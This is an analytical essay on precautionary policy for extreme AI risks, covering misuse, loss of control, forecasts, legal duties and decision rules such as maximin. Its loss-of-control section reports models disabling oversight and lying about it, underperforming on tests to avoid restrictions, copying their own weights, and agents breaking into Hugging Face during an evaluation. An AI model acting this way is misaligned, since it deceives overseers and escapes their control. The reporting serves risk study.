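# Precautionary policy for extreme risks from advanced AI

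## Extreme risks from advanced AI and what is uncertain about them

Precautionary policy means acting against a grave possible harm before there is proof it will occur. Since at least the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments have argued over whether artificial intelligence calls for such policy. The answer depends partly on what the harms are, how AI could cause them, and how much anyone knows about their likelihood.

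The argument is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models handle many kinds of task, such as writing, programming or operating a computer. "Advanced AI" covers frontier AI and its more capable successors. An extreme risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. This definition excludes many other reasonable worries, including fraud, faked images and lost jobs. A mitigation is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as training a model to refuse requests for weapon designs or blocking those requests with a filter before they reach the model.

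The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the fullest survey of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report contains no policy recommendations. It covers work published before December 2025, and AI has changed a lot since then.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

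At the end of 2025, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The best models of late 2026 often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

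AI also does a growing share of AI research, which could shorten the time between model generations. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) that the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions move the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. In what it called a guess, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the extra speed to AI by October 2026. It also concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion.

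### Misuse

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately causes harm with the help of an AI system. For example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon but lacks the training might ask a model for help. The model could gather published material that this person would have struggled to find or understand, explain it, and adapt it to their needs. It could also help find errors in laboratory work, providing some of the practical knowledge that people normally gain only through laboratory experience. The attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials, carry out a complex procedure correctly, and release the pathogen. If it spreads from person to person, the damage can far exceed what the attacker could have done directly.

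The early steps have the best evidence behind them. The *Safety Report* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. During 2025 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, though the tests had not shown that the models gave such help. Specialised biological design tools have fewer protections. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

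Experts disagree about how much all this raises the chance of an actual attack. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. A recent study found that AI helped substantially on harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they used small samples and models that are now outdated. Treaties and national security law prevent researchers from testing actual weapons work. Some experts think that getting materials and doing the hands-on work remain serious obstacles for novices. Experts also disagree about whether AI helps novices at all or mainly makes trained people faster.

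A large cyberattack follows a similar path with fewer physical obstacles. The attacker uses AI to find a flaw in widely used software, write code that exploits it, and attack many targets at once. The harm is greatest when the targets are power grids, hospitals or banks. In one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. Bengio and colleagues report that, up to the end of 2025, AI had mainly made existing kinds of attack faster and larger. They could not tell how far it had increased the number of attacks, because better detection would also increase the number recorded. Defenders can use the same tools to find and patch flaws first, and nobody has established whether attackers or defenders gain more. The documented attacks involve things like stolen credentials and automated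 scanning, and their effects fall far short of mass death.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. It can happen without anyone intending harm. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes how it can begin in training. Developers reward a model for results, but the reward rarely captures everything they want, and the training data never covers every situation. The model can therefore learn a goal that differs from the intended one without anybody noticing. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

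This is harmless in a game, but it would not be in a far more capable system with an unwanted goal. Being switched off would prevent the system from reaching that goal, and almost any goal would give it the same reason to avoid correction, even without malice or consciousness. Such a system might gain people's trust, acquire money, hide security flaws in the code it writes, or copy itself across servers as computer worms do. If it did these things skilfully enough, people would find it hard to intervene, and at some point intervention would stop working. The paper also describes how people could gradually hand over control as companies and armies that check every AI decision lose out to rivals that do not.

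The *Safety Report* deals mainly with the active version and names three conditions for it. The system must be capable of undermining control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to move money.

Laboratory experiments have produced some behaviours that could contribute to a loss of control. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when the instructions mentioned that high scores would lead to restrictions. One copied what the researchers had presented as its own weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) to a new server. Leading models also regularly recognise that they are being tested, which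 makes other test results harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 could not bring about a loss of control, because agents lost track of long tasks and models could not reliably get past the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Experts disagree about the longer term. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

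Events in 2026 cast doubt on the reassuring part of that judgment. During the summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, reviewed the case in September. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concludes that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system, outside any laboratory experiment. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery.

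The two sides disagree less about the facts than the titles suggest. The panel calls neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. People halted the incident, so it was not a loss of control in the sense defined above. It might count under the panel's looser definition, which covers cases where humans cannot "reliably" direct, constrain or stop a system. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. In its preliminary report, which Rudaw covered, the panel finds "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions. These three assessments are not independent confirmations, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the *Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and is first author of the 2024 paper.

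### Risk and uncertainty

Economists distinguish risk from uncertainty, and usually credit the distinction to Frank Knight, who drew it in 1921. Under risk, experience supplies the probabilities. An insurer does not know which houses will burn next year but has decades of fires to count. Under uncertainty there is no such record, and a probability expresses somebody's judgment. (The phrase "extreme risk" uses the word in its everyday sense. Most extreme risks from AI are, in Knight's terms, uncertainties.)

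Researchers can measure some steps in each route to disaster, such as how often a filter stops a dangerous request or how much better novices do at a laboratory task with a model's help. Even with good measurements of these steps, they cannot measure the probability of the disaster itself, because there have been no AI-assisted pandemics to count and no one can test a system that has not been built.

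In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over the danger of extinction, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) presents the figure as the chance without proper safeguards and adds that Hubinger considers current risks low. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) gives the figure without that condition. These are very different claims, because only the unconditional figure has to account for the chance that people adopt safeguards. Gold objects that the public hears an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting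 one. The objection is correct, and it means that the 10% cannot be read like an insurer's figure. But it does not show that the true chance is lower, since the same lack of a record would undercut a confident estimate of 0.1%.

### How far forecasts diverge

Forecasts of how fast AI will improve have more evidence behind them, since forecasters can check the early ones. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has checked its own. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. After overestimating the pace of progress in that scenario, the group went on to underestimate it. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's findings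 implied for November.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods produce different dates. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives mid-to-late 2027, staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028, and the group's main model, once fitted to METR's figure, gives February 2027.

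METR's report was the largest influence on the change. The group concludes from it that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This matches the arithmetic, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, but METR called the 80% a guess.

A survey of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, produced very different numbers. It asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters said 2047.

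Multiplying the medians gives, very roughly, a 20% chance by 2039. So AI Futures puts roughly even odds on AI surpassing the very best experts within about fourteen months, while the median expert on the panel thought AI would probably still not meet a lower bar thirteen years from now. The questions were worded differently, and the panel's included a cost limit, but these differences are too small to explain the gap. Timing may explain some of it, because the panel answered in April and May, half a year before METR's report.

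One of the panel's short-range forecasts may have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. METR reported 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left.

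The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the most extreme of these warnings, saying in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026) relays the warning in *Quickly, There's No Time* and notes that there are many sceptics. Christiano's and Hubinger's statements are about catastrophe, while the dates from the AI Futures Project and the panel are about what AI will be able to do. Someone who expects control methods to keep up could accept the earliest of those dates and still think disaster unlikely.

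*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Choosing the right expert would therefore still leave much of the uncertainty unresolved.

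## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle grew out of the work of chemical, food and fisheries regulators, who have faced uncertainty of this kind for decades. It is a family of rules holding that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. Its supporters usually cite past cases such as asbestos. Regulators disregarded early warnings about it because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came it was too late for many of the people who had breathed it in.

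The precautionary principle has many formulations, and critics often attack a different version from the one being defended. Three texts have shaped most of the debate.

### Three texts

Governments most often cite Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, when there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against it. Cost-effective here means achieving the aim at the lowest cost, whether or not the benefits exceed that cost.

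The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* came out of a 1998 meeting convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote it, and no government signed it. The statement calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Under the statement, whoever wants to carry out the activity bears the burden of proof. The decision must be open and democratic, and whoever makes it must examine the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

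The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is a guide for officials on applying the principle. The Commission wrote it partly to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. Before invoking the principle, officials must identify a possible harmful effect and evaluate the science as completely as they can. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, they decide whether to act. The Commission regards this as a political judgment about how much risk society will accept, and says the right decision is sometimes to do nothing.

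If officials do act, the measure must be proportional to the chosen level of protection. This excludes aiming for zero risk, but it allows a total ban where nothing less would work. Officials must treat comparable cases alike and keep the measure consistent with those already taken in similar fields where the science is complete. They must also examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, including non-economic ones, and give health more weight than money. The measure is provisional, but it can stay in force for as long as the data remain inadequate, because the Commission ties its review to the progress of knowledge. Officials can also assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

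### Weak and strong versions

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains that the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every formulation of the principle. A damage condition sets how bad the threat must be, a knowledge condition sets how much evidence of it there must be, and the third part is the remedy that follows if both conditions hold.

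| Text | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, short of full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread Statement | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causal links unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
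| Commission's Communication | Effects inconsistent with the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Proportional and reviewable measures, or none |

Weak versions of the principle rule out only scientific uncertainty as a justification for inaction. The Rio text is a weak version. As Turner and Hartzell point out, people who take no precautions still comply with it if they give a reason other than scientific uncertainty.

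Strong versions forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe. The clearest example is the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982. Under the charter, "the activities should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The Wingspread text is similar but does not specify how much proof the proponent needs. Critics often assume it requires absolute proof of safety, which nobody could give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the idea is that proponents should prove safety up to some threshold.

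The Commission's rules mostly follow a weak version of the precautionary principle. They apply a strong version to products such as drugs, pesticides and food additives, which companies cannot sell until they have produced evidence of safety, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule.

### Does the weak version change anything?

The debate over AI suggests that not everyone follows the weak version of the principle. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Laws of Fear* (2005) is the best-known attack on the principle, considers the weak version trivial because he thinks everyone already follows it. But *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argued that any regulation aimed at existential threats from AI should wait until regulators know more. McGinnis also relied on the benefits of AI, which the Rio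 text allows, but the weak version rules out waiting for more knowledge.

The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the weak principle also matters because it restricts the methods a government can use to make decisions. A standard cost-benefit analysis weights each outcome by its probability. If nobody can supply the probabilities, a government that refuses to act without such an analysis will never act, which the weak principle forbids.

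### The paralysis objection

Sunstein's main objection is to the strong version, which he reads as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Every option carries some such risk, including regulation. A rule that holds back AI models might also hold back a vaccine they would have helped design. The strong principle therefore forbids both the release of the models and the rule against it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, makes this argument about AI and concludes that nobody can yet judge whether the harms of AI or the loss of its benefits would be worse.

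The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein is attacking a straw man. The objection assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most formulations require a serious threat, and in the historical cases those risks were usually far from equal. I find this reply only partly convincing.

The Wingspread text has no severity threshold, so Sunstein describes it fairly. People disagree about whether the risks are equal in the case of AI, and the history of asbestos cannot settle that disagreement.

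Limiting the principle to catastrophes does not solve the problem either. Manson considered a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe requires a precaution. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. But a different god might punish people who believe in order to avoid punishment. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe. A halt to AI development, for example, could conceivably start a war between the states enforcing it and those evading it.

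Steel responds by changing the knowledge condition. Regulators first choose a safety target and define harm as missing it. They then look for the least demanding standard of evidence under which the principle does not also rule out the precaution it recommends. Requiring only that harm be possible fails this test, because the precaution could be catastrophic too. A higher standard might require a mechanism that scientists find credible, with some experimental support. If the original threat meets that standard and the dangers of the precaution do not, the recommendation stands. If several precautions pass, regulators choose the cheapest.

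This removes the contradiction but does not guarantee an answer. If the evidence that a precaution would be catastrophic is as good as the evidence for the original threat, the principle rules out both options when its standard of evidence is low and neither when it is high. Turner and Hartzell also point out that the more evidence a version of the principle requires, the less useful it is under the scientific uncertainty it was meant to address.

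### Peterson's incoherence argument

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that every serious formulation of the principle, when used as a decision rule, contradicts reasonable conditions of rational choice. One of these is an Archimedean condition, which roughly means that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth accepting for the sake of something else.

A rule that Peterson formulated in 2003 excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed limit. It therefore excludes an option with a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe, however good that option is in every other respect. The rule is inconsistent with an Archimedean condition, under which some chance of catastrophe is small enough to accept.

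Randall objects that Peterson's proof assumes a decision-maker who can list every outcome, rank them all and compare their likelihoods. Someone who can do this has little need of the principle, which is meant for cases where such information is missing. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, disputes three of the premises, including the Archimedean one, arguing that some losses and gains may have no common scale.

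If, as the second reply holds, no gain can ever make up for a higher chance of extinction, a regulator must reject every policy that raises that chance by even one in a trillion. Most large policies probably shift it slightly up or down, so this rule again leads to paralysis. Peterson's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid absolute rules. It is a much weaker objection to the Commission's version, which requires officials to weigh costs and benefits and rejects the pursuit of zero risk.

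### A test case: releasing an open-weight model

Suppose a company wants to release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Like several developers in 2025, it has no proof that its model would help a novice make a biological weapon, but it cannot rule this out. The extra safeguards those developers added would be less effective here, because people who download the model can try to remove them, and the company cannot recall downloaded copies. But an open release would also let researchers study the model and adapt it cheaply, including for medicine.

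The Rio text is about the environment, so it applies here only by analogy. Under it, the company could not skip inexpensive precautions merely because no study had proved that the model helps novices. The company could still release the model for another reason, for instance that equally capable models were already available.

The Wingspread text would require the company to take precautions and bear the burden of proof, but it does not specify which precautions. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the harm, and repairing it afterwards. For this company, that could mean keeping the weights private, removing dangerous knowledge before release, helping to pay for vaccine stockpiles, or setting up a compensation fund. The World Charter's rule is clearer. It would prohibit release until people fully understand the effects, which might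 never happen for a general-purpose model.

The Commission's conditions give the most guidance. Officials would first ask for a study of how much the model helps novices. They would then look for a less restrictive measure that protects people equally well, such as offering the model only through the company's servers, where staff can filter requests and close accounts. They would also consider the drawbacks for users who need to run the model on their own machines, such as a hospital with confidential records.

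The review condition favours waiting, because officials can lift a delay when better evidence arrives but cannot reverse a release. However, researchers cannot legally test actual weapons work, so the data could remain inadequate for years, and a provisional delay could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

If the mere possibility of harm is enough to forbid an action, withholding the model is also forbidden, because it might prevent someone from stopping a natural pandemic. If the standard is instead a credible mechanism with some experimental support, the danger of release arguably meets it, given the virology results, though experts disagree about how far a novice would get. The danger of withholding the weights probably does not meet it as long as vaccine researchers can use the model through the company's servers. Steel's test therefore supports restricted access.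 It would give much less support to a ban on all biological uses of the model, which would cut off those researchers.

### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They claim that precaution is a general principle of international law and now extends beyond the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. In their view, the threat counts as serious and irreversible because many leading experts fear that AI could cause extinction, and scientific disagreement does not excuse inaction. They also argue that the human right to life requires states to protect people from such threats, including those created by private companies.

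The first step is the weakest, and the article's own footnotes contain much of the evidence against it. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still lacked "authoritative formulation". A WTO panel said in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described only "a trend" towards customary status. The European Commission had declared in 2000 that precaution was a "full-fledged and general principle of international law", but the European Communities had an interest in that position as defendants in both trade disputes.

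Even if the principle is part of international law, it may permit states to act without requiring them to. To argue that states have a duty to act, Druzin and colleagues rely largely on the same 2011 opinion, in which the chamber held that states sponsoring deep-seabed mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". AI could probably meet that standard, especially after the Hugging Face break-in. But the chamber was interpreting obligations under the law of the sea, and no comparable treaty deals with extinction from AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not specifically address extinction.

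The right to life is a better foundation, because it binds states whether or not precaution is a general principle. It appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and arguably also binds states outside the treaty as customary law. This matters for China, which has signed the covenant but not ratified it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in 2019 that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if no one dies. The European Court of Human Rights has also required states to regulate dangerous activities before an accident happens.

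Applying these authorities to AI would extend them considerably. The Committee endorsed a precautionary approach in a passage about environmental damage and climate change. The European cases involved hazards that engineers understand well, such as a waste site and a reservoir. In cases about protecting particular people from attack, the same court has required a "real and immediate risk". The paper also cites *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered threats from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government accused of neglecting AI risk could likewise argue that it still has time to act.

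The law gives firmer support to governments that choose to act. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeals body held that a country setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A government that restricted an AI model for similar reasons could cite that ruling in its defence.

If the duty does exist, it is fairly modest. States would have to assess the risks, pass laws that deter threats to life, supervise dangerous activities and cooperate with one another, but they would have considerable freedom over how. Druzin and colleagues go further, proposing that no AI product should reach the market until its potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, are fully understood. This applies the World Charter's strong rule to AI, and they concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way does not yet have enough international support.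 In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the Uruguay River, the International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into the treaty at issue.

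## Decision rules for catastrophes of unknown probability

A government that accepts the case for precaution must still choose between particular options, often without knowing how likely the worst outcome is. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has several rules for this. They differ in how much a decision-maker must know to use them, as an invented example shows.

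A company has built a new AI system and can release it now or test it for some months first. The system is either safe or hazardous, and nobody knows which. If it is hazardous, the tests will reveal this and the company will never release it. The numbers below are the values of each outcome to society, in arbitrary units.

| | System is safe | System is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −10,000 |
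| Delay | 90 | −20 |

Waiting reduces the payoff by 10 if the system is safe, because people get the benefits later, but it replaces a catastrophe with a small loss if the system is hazardous.

### Four rules

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. If p is the probability that the system is hazardous, the expected value of releasing it is 100(1 − p) − 10,000p and that of delaying is 90(1 − p) − 20p. Delaying has the higher expected value when p exceeds 10/9,990, or about 0.1%.

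Of the four rules, this one needs the most information: a complete list of outcomes, a value for each on a common scale, and a probability for each. Even the list can be hard to complete. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes a warning from the economists Grant and Quiggin about choices between a well-understood option and one full of "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, analyzing only the known risks will make the second option look better than it is. With AI, some surprises could also be very good, such as cures nobody has thought of.

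Maximin means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcomes are −10,000 for releasing and −20 for delaying, so the company delays, whatever p is. The decision-maker needs only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. But the benefits don't affect the choice, so the company would still delay if releasing a safe system were worth a million.

Sunstein, who attacked the strong precautionary principle, proposes a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005). It allows regulators to follow maximin when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. To apply it, regulators have to know how bad the harm would be and that scientists cannot estimate how likely it is.

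In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) also asks what regulators would lose by following maximin. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, with no probabilities available. Maximin favours a ban, but if society can easily absorb a $10 million loss, the ban makes little sense. Maximin is most reasonable when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and their best cases are fairly close. Regulators can often judge whether these conditions hold from the rough size of the gains and losses. In the release example, the worst cases differ by 9,980 and the best cases by 10, so maximin is reasonable and favours delay.

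The fourth rule comes from Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. It concerns ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. They argue that nobody should take an action that might ruin humanity as a whole unless it is nearly certain to be safe. They measure harm over the whole time it lasts, so they count extinction, which is permanent, as infinite harm. Any non-zero probability multiplied by an infinite harm is still infinite, and no finite benefit can make up for it.

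The decision therefore depends on whether the harm could spread through the whole system or would stay local, not on the size of the probability. Taleb and colleagues would let governments weigh the costs and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would be local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants. Their rule requires the company to wait if −10,000 stands for human extinction, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies if it stands for a large local accident.

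But the infinite cost brings back the paralysis objection. If delay also carried some tiny chance of extinction, both options would have an infinite expected cost, and nobody could rank them. Taleb and colleagues treat some chances as practically zero because life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. This answers the objection for everyday activities, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two new AI policies.

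### How far the rules agree

Once p is above about 0.1%, all four rules favour delay if the harm is bad enough for the last two to apply. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, criticises the precautionary principle but still concludes that expected value alone justifies great caution about novel, transformative technologies. With stakes like these, the choice of rule matters less than the probability. Releasing is worth about 99 and delaying about 90 when p is 0.01%, but when p is 1%, releasing is worth −1 and delaying about 89.

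Other rules give similar results. Under minimax regret, one chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the outcome one gets and the best one could have had. The company's regret could be as high as 10 if it delays and 9,980 if it releases, so it delays. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a middle position that gives worst cases extra weight but still considers other outcomes. The simplest rule of this kind scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. In this example, the rule favours delay if the worst outcome gets more than about a thousandth of the weight.

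The company also does not need an exact probability. Sunstein describes cases of "bounded uncertainty", in which people know only that a probability lies within some range. If the company knows only that p is between 1% and 60%, it should delay, because delay is better across the whole range. If the range runs from one in a million to 10%, the company cannot use expected value to decide without judging where in the range p lies.

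The 0.1% figure depends on the payoffs. Delay has the higher expected value when the odds that the system is hazardous exceed the loss from delaying a safe system divided by the harm prevented by delaying a hazardous one. Here that ratio is 10 divided by 9,980. Suppose the loss were 5,000 instead, because a safe system would quickly cure diseases that kill many people. The threshold would then rise to about 33%. Maximin would still favour delay at a probability of one in a trillion, so the two rules would disagree over a wide range of probabilities.

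The example also assumes that delay prevents the catastrophe. If the tests detect a hazard only one time in ten, and the company releases the system whenever they find nothing, the threshold rises to about 1%. If they detect it one time in a hundred, it rises to about 9%. If they never detect it, or if a rival releases an equally hazardous system in the meantime, the delay achieves nothing.

Imperfect tests are an even bigger problem for maximin. If a hazardous system can pass the tests, the worst outcome is −10,000 whether or not the company waits, so maximin favours neither option. Phillips-Robins (2022) makes this point about pandemics in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*. Various policies would make a disastrous pandemic less likely, but none would rule it out, so maximin cannot help a government choose between them. Most real safeguards for AI also reduce the risk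 of catastrophe without eliminating it, so the same problem arises.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known criticism of maximin, in response to the philosopher John Rawls, who had used the rule to derive principles of justice. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death. A follower of maximin must take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is, and by the same reasoning could never cross a street.

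Harsanyi argued that it is irrational to let a possibility settle a decision regardless of how unlikely it is. This is close to the Archimedean condition in Peterson's argument. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only when they are about as good as the choices that maximize expected value.

Rawls replied that maximin was for large questions about how to organise society, not small ones such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi answered that he could easily rewrite his examples to involve hundreds of thousands of people, and asked at what number the principles of morality were supposed to change. That is a good answer if size is the only difference, but Taleb and colleagues point to another. A pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else, whereas extinction kills everyone and ends all later choices. This explains why extinction deserves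 special treatment, but not why a one-in-a-trillion chance of it should outweigh everything else.

Sunstein gives a better reply, which is that air travel has a known accident rate, so the New Yorker has good reason to call a crash unlikely. Defenders of maximin intend it for cases where nobody has such information, and someone who avoids a catastrophe in those cases is not ignoring evidence that it is unlikely.

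Many economists deny that catastrophes of unknown probability exist. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Phillips-Robins applies this to governments, arguing that policymakers have to choose, even if they choose to do nothing, and that every choice is an implicit bet on how things will turn out. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about strangers and mysterious noises. An observer could infer probabilities from their behaviour, but this would not show that the dogs know the odds.

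This dispute makes little difference in the release example. A company that wants to maximise expected value and chooses to delay is acting as if p were above 0.1%. It does not have to believe any particular figure, and its choice is not evidence about the true figure.

### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out when maximin is reasonable, building on conditions that Rawls had proposed. In one of his examples, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, B seems the obvious choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions:

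1. Probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rules out have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

AI meets the first condition fairly clearly, because forecasts diverge widely and there is no record of similar disasters. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, uses runaway AI as an example of an unprecedented event whose likelihood may be impossible to quantify. This uncertainty would stop mattering if better evidence put the whole plausible range of probabilities on one side of the break-even point.

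The second condition is much harder to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner addressed a similar difficulty with climate change by arguing that the cost of stabilising emissions was large but manageable. Sunstein finds it implausible that governments should care so little about a cost that could push people into poverty.

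Whether AI meets the condition depends on the precaution. A few months of testing gives up a few months of benefits, while a permanent ban gives up all of them. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some losses are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Even a ban could meet the condition on that reading, but the reading leads back to the kind of absolute rule that Peterson's argument counts against.

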